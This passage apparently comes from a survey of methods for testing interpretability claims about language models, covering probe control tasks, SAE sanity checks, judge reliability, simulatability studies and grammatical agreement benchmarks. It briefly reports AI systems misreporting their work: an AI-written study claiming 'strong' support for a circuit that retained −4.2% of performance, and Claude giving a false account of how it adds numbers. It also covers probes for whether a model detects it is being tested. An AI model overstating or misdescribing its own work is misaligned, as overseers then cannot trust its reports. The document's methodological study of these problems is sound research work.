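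If the tester shuffles the arbitrary labels across sentences instead of fixing one per noun, nothing connects the training labels to the test labels, and the control should score about 50%. A score of 85% would then suggest an error, such as test sentences in the training data. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50% on a task where the real probes reached almost 100%.

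Two papers criticise the fixed-label version. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe, which scored 74.48% on the control task. By the selectivity measure it was the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments ranked it as the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on the control task can come only from the probe.

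A more general approach is to design the control around whatever shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes still beat this control.

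### Compare with random parts of the same size

A model or SAE has so many components that some will look meaningful by chance. The control is to run the same test on an equal number of components chosen or built at random.

An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values. In a third version, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs came close to normal ones in how well labels predicted when features were active (0.87 against 0.90), how well single features identified a concept (0.69 against 0.72) and how well edits changed one fact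 without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

The third version, which produced the most striking results, is only partly random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves room for learning. With a fully random decoder, the editing score fell to about 0.6 and the share of variation that the SAE could rebuild fell from 0.85 to 0.58, so those two tests do measure some effect of learning. The single-feature test hardly does, since a fully random decoder matched the normal SAE at 0.70 in one setting. Among more than 70,000 features, one is likely to correlate with almost any concept. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

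To get a baseline for a circuit, the tester removes random sets of components that are the same size as the circuit. In one case discussed below, removing the claimed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

### Compare with simple methods

The obvious baseline for steering is to write the instruction in the prompt, and for a probe it is a classifier given only the text. In tests with planted behaviour, prompting alone is also a baseline, because it may reveal what the method is supposed to uncover.

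The benchmark AxBench reported that even simple baselines steer models better than SAEs do. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page of rap verses about interpretability on a Stanford site, cites a reply titled *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. The results of such comparisons can depend on how much each method was tuned, so a fair comparison gives both the same data and effort.

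A simple baseline can also expose a flaw in the test data. Several groups have looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents whether the model thinks someone is testing it. They subtract the average activation on prompts that resemble ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined the 400 items that these groups use to score the direction. The "test" items are artificial multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, so the two sets differ in form. A direction built to carry no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

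### Repeat with other seeds and wordings

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features, and in a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B the figure was 30%. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a given one appeared in none of the others.

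Many of the unshared features had good labels, so a feature that appears in only one run isn't necessarily meaningless. The absence of a deception feature from one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception. ReLU SAEs, an older design, were more stable than the newer TopK SAEs. Testers who use public SAEs should check how their makers set the seeds. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it used the same seed for every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection.

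Wording can affect results even more than the seed. Noël wrote six phrases that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs and kept the task text identical. Across four Qwen2.5 models, larger models appeared better at recognising tests with 21 of the pairs and worse with the other 15. Two published studies disagree on this question, and both results fall within the range Noël produced by changing the wording.

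Only 0.8% of the variation in scores came from differences between the models. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, a study with one wording scored 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise this to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Noël tested only four models and chose varied wordings, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere. However, both signs also appeared in two other model families.

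### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers first state which questions about the model the explanation $e$ should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure error. They then estimate its average error,

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{model's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big],$$

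where $q$ is a question, such as what the model would output if someone changed a given activation, and $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. They report the error with its uncertainty, compare it with stated alternatives such as random weights, and say whether other explanations do equally well.

The last requirement covers a problem that testing on random weights can't reveal. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A or only B reproduces this behaviour. But if the tester sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1 and the circuit with only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components passes every test of this kind. Without these tests, a report can claim only that either component is enough to reproduce the behaviour.

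One objection is that the field needs better methods more than it needs statistics. The paper replies that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on probe size, are already statistical remedies. It exempts exploratory work and studies of what people understand. Its experiments apply the random-weight test only to probes on two small models, so they don't show how often published claims about circuits would pass it.

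### Rerun the code

These controls are reliable only if the code that implements them is correct. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reruns the experiments in interpretability projects and checks the claims against the results. They applied it to 10 replications and 10 open-ended studies by AI agents, and to 10 code repositories by human researchers.

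More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, most often a missing test of statistical significance. One AI-written report concluded that its results "strongly" supported a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another reported a correlation of 0.66, but its code had used only the first 20 examples, and the correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. In an AI-written study of how models handle unanswerable questions, the circuit mattered less than random components. One human project published no code for its probe analysis or robustness tests.

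These rates probably overstate how many findings are wrong, because a project failed a check if any of three runs failed it, and the checks included minor faults such as repeated code. AI agents also produced two thirds of the projects. The evidence for running the code is stronger. The agent that checked the projects agreed with human experts on more than 80% of judgements when it could run the code, but on only about 45% when it could not. It caught 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, plus 51 they missed.

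The experts found 20 problems that the agent missed. In one, a report presented a neuron's effect as an average over the full task, but the number came from a single translation task.

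## Human tests: fluency, plausibility and prediction

People can test an explanation by rating it, or by using it to predict what the model will do on a new input. Ratings mostly reflect how the text reads, but predictions can be checked against what the model does, so good prose alone doesn't produce a high score. Language models now often replace the human participants in both tests, so testers need to know how well they substitute for people.

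### What raters score

In a rating study, participants read an explanation and score it on a short scale. They may rate how natural the text reads (fluency), whether they can follow it (clarity), and whether they feel it helped them (helpfulness). Helpfulness ratings do not measure whether the explanation actually helped.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) reports a typical study of ELIA, a web application in which one language model writes plain-English explanations of heat maps, circuits and other analyses of a second model. Eighteen computer science undergraduates rated each page from 1 to 5 for visual clarity, ease of use and plausibility. The heat map did worst, with a median of 3 for ease of use, while a plot on another page got a median of 5 for clarity. These ratings are useful to someone designing the interface.

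The students also answered three multiple-choice questions per page. Novices got 95% right and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that ELIA helps beginners catch up, but easy questions would also produce this pattern.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each explanation on a six-statement questionnaire. It marked each statement −1 (disagree), 0 (neutral) or 1 (agree), for a total between −6 and 6. Most statements concern qualities that a reader can judge, such as whether the explanation is clear or has enough detail, but one says that the explanation accurately reflects the model's decision-making. GPT-4o received the question, the answer and some reference explanations, but no information about the explained model's computation, so its rating of that statement could reflect only whether the explanation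 sounded accurate.

### Agreement between raters, and the trouble with fluency

Ratings are worth little if two raters give the same text different scores. The simplest check is the percentage of texts on which they agree, but two raters who give almost everything top marks will agree often without reading carefully. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}.$$

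For an ordered scale, $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average difference between the two raters' scores for the same text, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average difference after pairing their scores at random. This version is called linear kappa. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more raters.

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, steered, prompted or fine-tuned models to write about a given concept. They rated about 1,200 of the resulting texts from 0 to 2 without knowing which method had produced each one, and used linear kappa to measure how well their ratings agreed with those of a language model judge. The chance column below follows from their other figures.

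| Rating | Same score | Average difference | Difference expected by chance | Linear kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept is present | 84% | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.779 |
| Fluency | 85% | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.620 |
| Follows the instruction | 69% | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.456 |

The judge matched people slightly more often on fluency than on the concept, but kappa is clearly lower for fluency because most texts got the same fluency score. As a result, even randomly paired fluency ratings would differ by only 0.44.

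This lack of spread also makes fluency a poor way to compare explanation methods. If nearly every explanation gets a 2, the ranking depends on the few that don't and on noise. The texts in this comparison included some that steering had damaged, so explanations that a current model writes without steering probably vary even less in fluency. Claude's false account of how it adds two numbers, described earlier, would get full marks for fluency.

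### Do plausible explanations tend to be faithful?

If plausibility and faithfulness rose together, testers could use easy-to-collect ratings instead of more demanding tests of the model's internals. Yeo and colleagues looked for this link in six versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning.

They measured faithfulness with activation patching. First they replaced a few words in the question so that the correct answer changed. Then they restored one activation at a time from the original run and recorded how far each brought back the original output. They did this once for the model's answer and once for its explanation, which gave two maps of causal effects across words and layers, $C_a$ and $C_e$. The score is the cosine similarity of the maps:

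$$\mathrm{CaF} = \cos(C_a, C_e).$$

A high faithfulness score means the model drew on similar words and layers when it answered and when it explained. On both datasets, models with more plausible explanations also scored higher on faithfulness. Yeo and colleagues urge caution because the sample is small.

The comparison is between models, and the instruction-tuned ones did well on both measures. It doesn't show whether the more plausible of two explanations from the same model is also the more faithful, which a user of that model would need to know.

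The faithfulness score, CaF, is also open to doubt because it doesn't check what the explanation says. A model could attend to the right words and still describe its reasoning falsely. Another measure, CC-SHAP, which compares attributions over the input words, sometimes gives the opposite ranking. On a dataset of statements that violate common sense, the instruction-tuned 27-billion-parameter model scored higher than the untuned one on CaF (0.51 against 0.39) but lower on CC-SHAP (0.76 against 0.82).

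*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports less encouraging results. In the study, 28 people predicted a model's answers with and without its explanations. With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. People evidently found the explanations convincing but learned little from them about what the model would do.

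So a plausibility rating can support the claim that an audience finds an explanation convincing, but on this evidence it shouldn't be used to support the claim that the explanation describes the model accurately.

### Fluency as a check on steering

Fluency ratings are much more useful when the text comes from a steered model. A steering vector that is too strong can make the model repeat itself or write fragments. A tester who counts only mentions of the target concept would record such output as a success.

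*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark in which simple baselines steered better than SAEs, guards against this by having GPT-4o-mini rate each steered response three times, in separate prompts. The concept score $C$ measures how well the response incorporates the target concept, the instruction score $I$ how closely it relates to the user's request, and the fluency score $F$ how well it reads. Each score is 0, 1 or 2, and the judge must write a short justification before giving it. In an earlier attempt with a single prompt for everything, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction.

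The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}},$$

with $S = 0$ if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average would be 1.33. A method therefore can't make up for gibberish by mentioning the concept more often.

In one example, Wu and colleagues used an SAE feature to steer Gemma 2 9B towards positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences, then asked it to explain natural selection. It described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic participants. The judge gave the answer 2 for fluency and 1 each for the concept and the instruction, for an overall score of 1.2.

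The full benchmark covers 500 concepts, with ten instructions for each. Five of the instructions serve to choose the steering strength and the other five to test it. These are the average scores for some of the methods, over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models:

| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
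| ReFT-r1, a direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

An average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the SAE-steered responses got a zero on at least one rating, because the ratings are whole numbers and any response without a zero scores at least 1. Readers can't tell from the average whether those responses lacked the concept, ignored the instruction or weren't fluent, and each failure would need a different fix. The formula also treats the three ratings alike, so a fluent response that barely expresses the concept gets the same score as an awkward one that expresses it fully. Testers should publish the three ratings separately alongside the combined score.

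The ranking of SAEs also depends on how testers choose the features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure and brought SAEs close to the LoRA score. Wu and colleagues had noted that poor automatic labels partly caused the low SAE scores. But better labels may not be enough, since Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, found only a weak link between an SAE's label score and its AxBench score.

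AxBench tests only whether a steering method can add a concept, and it misses some of the damage steering can cause. Macocco and colleagues also tested removal, by trying to make models less toxic, and found that prompting and fine-tuning lost the advantage they had in adding concepts. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, added tests of knowledge, mathematics, safety and social bias. Among the 23 methods they compared, no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt without also doing more damage overall. When they switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the concept often still appeared, but fluency and relevance to the instruction tended to fall. A fluency check in one language may therefore miss damage in another.

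Many papers use perplexity as a quicker fluency check. It measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so lower is supposed to be better. Macocco and colleagues show that this can fail because repetitive text is highly predictable and gets a good score. The type-token ratio, which divides the number of different words by the total number of words, followed the judge's fluency scores more closely. "The cat the cat the cat" has a ratio of 2/6. The ratio detects only repetition, so it works best as a first filter before a judge or a person reads the text.

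### How far model judges agree with people

The figures from Macocco and colleagues suggest that the judge's reliability depends on the question. Their judge agreed well with people about the concept but least well about whether a text followed the instruction. Much of that disagreement arose when a model was asked to "explain a belief" and defined the word "belief" instead of explaining a particular one. The judge counted this as following the instruction, while the human raters gave it only partial credit. Testers can find a mismatch like this by reading a sample of the disagreements, and then reword the judge's prompt.

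The human raters all scored the same 30 texts, and their average kappa with one another was 0.82, higher than the judge's kappa for each of these three ratings. But the raters were the paper's authors and had presumably discussed what the scores should mean, so outside raters might agree less.

A judge's fluency scores are especially unreliable in the middle of the scale. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared a judge with two human annotators on 100 texts from diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. Agreement was 99% on whether a text was positive or negative and 73% on fluency, but only 55% on fluency for texts that scored 3 out of 5. A judge can therefore identify ruined text, but its scores are weak evidence that one readable text is slightly better than another.

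*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) points to a similar problem. Fifteen paid raters and a judge scored the quality of analogies written by three models. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.66 overall, but it ranged from 0.81 for a Qwen model to 0.50 for a Llama model on which steering had little effect. The paper attributes the low Llama correlation to outputs that differed too little to rank reliably. If so, a judge is least reliable when two methods perform similarly, which is when a tester most needs it.

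The choice of judge model also matters. In a comparison of paired responses, *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found a kappa of 0.51 between people and the judge but only 0.39 between different judges. Repeating the ratings with a second judge model is an inexpensive way to check whether a result depends on the first.

Some validation studies are too small to provide strong evidence. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for numerical scores, of about 0.70 between GPT-4o-mini and a single human annotator on 50 texts. The paper also raises the concern that the same model often both writes and rates the texts in steering research. In AxBench, for example, GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that several methods learned from and then judged the results. If it gives higher scores to text in its own style, those methods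 could have an unfair advantage.

### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability is how well people can predict a model's output. In the usual test, participants first predict without the explanation and then with it, and the result is the gain in accuracy:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without explanation}.$$

An early example is Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, who tested whether explanations helped people predict model behaviour.

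Participants should predict the model's outputs on new inputs. If they are tested on the original question, a self-explanation that ends "so the answer is no" gives them the answer, and they can score perfectly without learning anything about the model.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for explanations in ordinary language. A person sees an input $x$, the model's output and its explanation $e_x$, and then infers the model's output for a different input $x'$. The inferred output is written $h(x')$, and the model's real output is $M(x')$. If the explanation gives no basis for an inference, the person declines to guess, written $h(x') = \bot$. Chen and colleagues call this counterfactual simulatability. It differs from the counterfactual simulation described earlier, in which participants say how an input would have to change to alter the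 output.

They want explanations to be precise, so that the inferences match the model's behaviour. One can write precision as

$$\text{precision} = P\big(h(x') = M(x') \mid h(x') \neq \bot\big).$$

They also want explanations to be general, so that people can use them for other inputs. Suppose a model answers no to "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and explains that people in the ancient world had no electronic devices. A reader can infer that the model will also say no about Plato and a smartphone, but can't infer what it would say about Aristotle and fish. Precision alone is not enough, because if the model had explained only that Aristotle had no laptop, the reader's inferences might still be correct, but there would be few of them.

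Hong and Roth used this design with yes/no questions that require some general knowledge. Each participant saw a question, the answer given by a "robot" (in fact GPT-4) and a changed version of the question. They predicted the robot's answer to the changed version, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Hong and Roth asked them to predict what the robot would say even if they thought it was wrong. Participants then repeated the task with the robot's explanation in view.

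The changed questions came from seven procedures. Three used language models to write them, and four changed something specific, such as replacing "all birds" with "some birds" or adding a relevant fact:

| How the question changed | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
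| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Fact added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| "All", "some" or similar changed | 82% | 84% |

Although the abstract describes the improvement as consistent, accuracy did not change in one row and fell slightly in another. The type of question affected accuracy far more than the explanation did. Accuracy without explanations varied by 46 points between rows, while explanations never added more than 6. A tester could therefore make a model look predictable or unpredictable by choosing the questions. The safest course is to fix the procedure for writing questions before seeing any results, and to report each type separately.

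The written reasons help explain the small gain. Participants did well when an explanation stated a rule that also covered the new question. For example, one participant used an explanation that mentioned free school lunch programmes to predict an answer about whether few students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations could also mislead, as when one compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and a participant took this as evidence of what the model would say about police officers. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

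Even a large gain would not show that the explanations are faithful, and Hong and Roth don't claim that those in their study are. Readers might correctly predict a model's answers from its stated rule about ancient people and modern devices, even if the model instead retrieves separate facts about each person.

### Language models as the readers

Studies with people are slow, so many researchers have language models make the predictions instead. Hong and Roth tested both people and models. With explanations, accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker judge model, about 15 for a stronger one, and 2 for people. On the questions that people had answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

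The gains aren't directly comparable. The judges first decided whether the available information allowed an inference, so they could apparently decline to answer. The weaker judge's accuracy of 40.5% on one set of yes/no questions, before it saw any explanations, suggests that declining counted as an error. A judge could then improve just by guessing more often. Suppose a judge answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right, then reads the explanations, answers 92 and gets 69 right. Its overall accuracy rises by 24 points, but it is right on 75% of the questions it attempts both times. Testers should either require an answer to every question or report how often the judge declined.

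Even with that fixed, the two judges disagree about how helpful the explanations are. The stronger judge gained less from them, at least partly because it already predicted the model better without help. A gain measured with one reader is therefore a poor guide to the gain for another, and explanations have less room to help more capable readers.

Readers may also just repeat the model's original answer. This works well when the new question is almost the same as the old one, and its accuracy is a useful baseline. Another good control is to show readers an explanation written for an unrelated question. If accuracy still improves, the improvement comes from the extra text or the second attempt rather than the content of the explanation.

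If the intended reader of the explanations is a model, such as an automated auditor, testers should measure how well that reader predicts the target model. For claims about people, the 60% match is too low for models to replace human participants, but a model can still help discard bad questions and unusable explanations before the human study.

### When each test is worth its cost

Human ratings of an explanation's fluency are rarely worth paying for. Quickly reading a few dozen examples will show whether the text is garbled, and the ratings otherwise mostly measure how well the underlying model writes. Clarity and plausibility ratings are worth collecting when the goal is to learn how the audience reacts, for example when a developer is choosing between two displays. A small group of raters can be enough to identify a confusing heat map.

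Every steering experiment needs a fluency check, and so does any model trained to show a hidden behaviour. A model judge is cheap enough to score every output. The tester can validate the judge by having at least two people rate a sample of 100 to 200 texts, with plenty from the middle of the scale and from each method being compared. If the methods' scores differ by less than the judge's scores typically differ from the human ratings, people should score the outputs that decide the result.

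Prediction tests with people are the most expensive, and they are worth it when someone claims that an explanation helps users anticipate a model. The cost depends mainly on how small a gain would matter. With separate groups of predictions and the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, and a 5% chance of a false alarm), each condition needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

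predictions, where $p$ is the typical accuracy and $d$ the gain. At an accuracy of 60%, detecting a gain of 10 points takes about 380 predictions per condition, but a gain of 2 points takes about 9,600. Hong and Roth had 700. Having the same people predict with and without the explanation can reduce the number. On the other hand, predictions by one person tend to resemble each other, so a few people answering many questions each provide less information than the total suggests.

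## Syntactic tests

Most explanations of a language model can't be checked against a known correct answer, but grammar can supply part of one. In "the children with the telescope are home", the verb is plural because "children" is plural. "Telescope" is singular and closer to the verb, so a model that reliably writes "are" in such sentences probably gets the number from "children". An attribution method that explains the choice of "are" should therefore identify "children" as the source.

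The answer is only partly known because grammar determines which verb form is correct, not how a model produces it. A model may use a cue other than grammar that usually gives the same verb form.

### The agreement test

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, built a test on this idea. It has four steps:

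1. Cut a Wikipedia sentence off just before its verb.
2. Let a trained network predict whether the verb will be singular or plural.
3. Run the attribution method to score each word's relevance to that prediction.
4. Give the method a hit if the word with the highest relevance is the subject.

Software finds the subjects, so the test needs no human annotators and can cover more than a million sentences. Poerner and colleagues count subject hits only where the network predicted the right grammatical number, because a network that gets it wrong may have relied on the wrong noun. A looser score also includes the wrong predictions and counts a hit when the method points to any noun with the predicted number. If the network predicts a singular verb after "the children with the telescope", a method that points to "telescope" scores a hit.

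Agreement usually depends on one word, which may be far from the verb. In other tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, many words each add a little evidence. To test methods on these tasks, Poerner and colleagues made hybrid documents by shuffling sentences from different texts and joining them in groups of ten. A network classifies each hybrid document, and the word that the interpretability method ranks as most relevant should come from a text whose true class matches the prediction.

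They preferred this to comparison with words that people had highlighted. In one collection of newsgroup posts, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A network probably learns to associate the name with electronics, but the human annotator did not mark it.

The table gives the percentage of hits for some of the methods. The ranges cover four networks for agreement and five for hybrid documents.

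| Method | Subject hits | Hybrid reviews | Hybrid newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP: divides the output score among the inputs, layer by layer | 86–91 | 84–92 | 79–89 |
| DeepLIFT: the same idea, relative to a blank input | 85–91 | 85–94 | 78–89 |
| Occlusion: blanks one word and measures the change | 85–91 | 61–84 | 60–82 |
| LIMSSE: fits a simple model to the network's outputs on short snippets | 62–67 | 91–94 | 83–89 |
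| Gradient size: how sensitive the output is to each word's vector | 19–63 | 61–70 | 25–79 |
| Always the last word | 66–67 | – | – |
| Random word | 27 | 66–70 | 19–22 |

LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues invented, was the best method on hybrid documents but did no better on the agreement test than always choosing the last word. Its snippets are at most six words long, so it can't detect a connection between words further apart. A ranking from one of these tests therefore doesn't hold for the other.

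The last-word baseline also shows that the subject comes directly before the verb in two thirds of the sentences. A method with a 90% hit rate could be right on all of these but only 70% of the rest, since $(90-67)/33 \approx 0.7$. On the roughly 20,000 sentences where a network predicted the wrong number, no method got more than 63% on the looser score.

### Why the sentence needs a distracting noun

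Suppose a worthless "method" always points to the noun nearest the verb. Here is how it would do on four sentences:

| Words before the verb | Verb | Nearest noun | Is it the subject? | Does it have the right number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the children | are | children | yes | yes |
| the children with the telescopes | are | telescopes | no | yes |
| the link provided by the editor above | encourages | editor | no | yes |
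| the children with the telescope | are | telescope | no | no |

The method finds the subject in one of four sentences but gets three out of four on the looser score. It would score very well on both measures if the test set were mostly sentences like "the children are". It fails on both only when a distracting noun differs in number from the subject, so testers should report results for such sentences separately.

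### From collected sentences to minimal pairs

In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) used templates instead of collected sentences, which differ in many ways at once. The templates let them vary the structure while controlling the words. They were testing models, not explanations, and a model passed an item if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. Hao (2020) reports in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* that Marvin and Linzen's network got 94% on simple sentences such as "The senators laugh". It got only 57%, where guessing gives 50%, when a phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs".

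Hao ran LRP on the same templates with a stronger network of the same type, and the results show a problem with Poerner and colleagues' rule that the subject must have the highest relevance. In sentences such as "The farmers smile and swim", the network chose the right form of the last verb 99% of the time, but the subject had the highest relevance in only 25% of cases. LRP fails by that rule, but Hao argues that the network takes the number from "smile", which is a good cue because it has the same subject.

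Poerner and colleagues assume that the network uses the subject and draw conclusions about the method, while Hao trusts the method and draws conclusions about the network. A low score is compatible with either view, and more attribution scores can't show which is right. To find out, the tester has to change the suspected cues and see whether the predicted verb changes.

Some cues are hard to anticipate. When Hao capitalised the first word of each sentence, accuracy on sentences like the one about the surgeon rose from 65% to 84%. Hao suggests that a capitalised "The" helps the network identify the likely subject. Poerner and colleagues give the example "few if any events in history are", where "few" is a reasonable clue to the plural although it isn't a noun.

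BLiMP, which Warstadt and colleagues released in 2020, extends the approach well beyond agreement. It has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence, and covers 13 areas of English grammar. One pair is "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". The score is the share of pairs for which

$$\log P(\text{acceptable sentence}) > \log P(\text{unacceptable sentence}).$$

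BLiMP by itself also tests only the model. To test explanations with it, someone has to specify which word in each sentence determines whether the sentence is acceptable.

### Contrastive explanations

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, did this for 12 of the 67 sets. They also changed the question from why the model predicted a word to why it predicted that word instead of another. After "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking", and an ordinary heat map tends to highlight "from", the last word. That is a sensible explanation for the "-ing" ending, but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying".

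A contrastive explanation scores each word by how much it favours the predicted word $t$ over a stated alternative $f$. With occlusion, which Yin and Neubig call erasure, the score for input word $x_i$ is

$$S^*(x_i) = \big[q(t \mid x) - q(t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(f \mid x) - q(f \mid x_{\neg i})\big],$$

where $q$ is the model's output score and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with that word blanked out. Suppose blanking "from" lowers the scores of "barking" and "crying" by 3 each. Its contrastive score is then 0. If blanking "dog" lowers "barking" by 2 and "crying" by 0.5, "dog" gets 1.5.

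Agreement tests may be unfair to explanations that aren't contrastive. Poerner and colleagues' networks could only answer "singular" or "plural", so explanations of their answers were already contrastive. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, and an ordinary explanation of why it predicted "are" may rightly give a high score to a word that makes any verb likely.

To score the explanations, Yin and Neubig rank the input words and take the average of $1/\text{rank}$ for the first word that counts as evidence. If that word comes first in one sentence and fourth in another, the score is $(1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625$. Overall, contrastive explanations did better than ordinary ones on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and the ordinary ones did not always beat random scores. The results for individual sets on GPT-2 vary a lot:

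| Test set | Random | Gradient × input | The same, contrastive | Erasure | The same, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject next to the verb ("Jeffrey hasn't") | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Evidence next to the noun ("this mouse") | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Distracting noun ("A sketch of lights doesn't") | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Random scores reach 0.85 in the top row because few words come before the verb. In the "this mouse" row, ordinary gradient × input is almost perfect, probably because it usually points to the last word before the prediction, which is the right answer here. With a distracting noun, it scores below random, and only its contrastive version is clearly better.

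Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to predict which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Their accuracy was 61.4% without an explanation, 63.1% with ordinary erasure and 64.6% with contrastive erasure. The students called 46.5% of the ordinary erasure explanations useful, compared with 64.9% of the contrastive ones. So contrastive explanations that do better on grammar tests may help people predict the model only slightly better than ordinary ones do.

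Other researchers have since used the same BLiMP sets and ranking score to compare attribution methods. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) applies them to models from the GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM families.

### CausalGym: changing the activations

Attribution scores concern input words, but many newer methods claim to find a direction in the activations that carries a grammatical property. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, provide 29 tasks for testing such claims. They mostly adapted them from SyntaxGym, an earlier collection for testing models. Unlike in BLiMP, both sentences in a pair are grammatical:

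- "The author near the senators" should continue with "is".
- "The authors near the senators" should continue with "are".

Each method proposes a direction. The tester runs the model on the "author" sentence but replaces the value along that direction with the value from the "authors" sentence, which is a form of activation patching. If the direction carries the subject's number, the model should now prefer "are". The score is

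$$\log\left(\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})} \cdot \frac{p'(\text{are})}{p'(\text{is})}\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability before the edit and $p'$ the probability after it. A score of 0 means no effect. An edit that turns odds of 4 to 1 for "is" into 4 to 1 for "are" scores $\log 16$, or about 2.8.

Arora and colleagues compared seven methods on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also ran a control task, in the spirit of Hewitt and Liang's for probes, in which the two answers became arbitrary words such as "dog" and "give". These are some of the results for the largest model:

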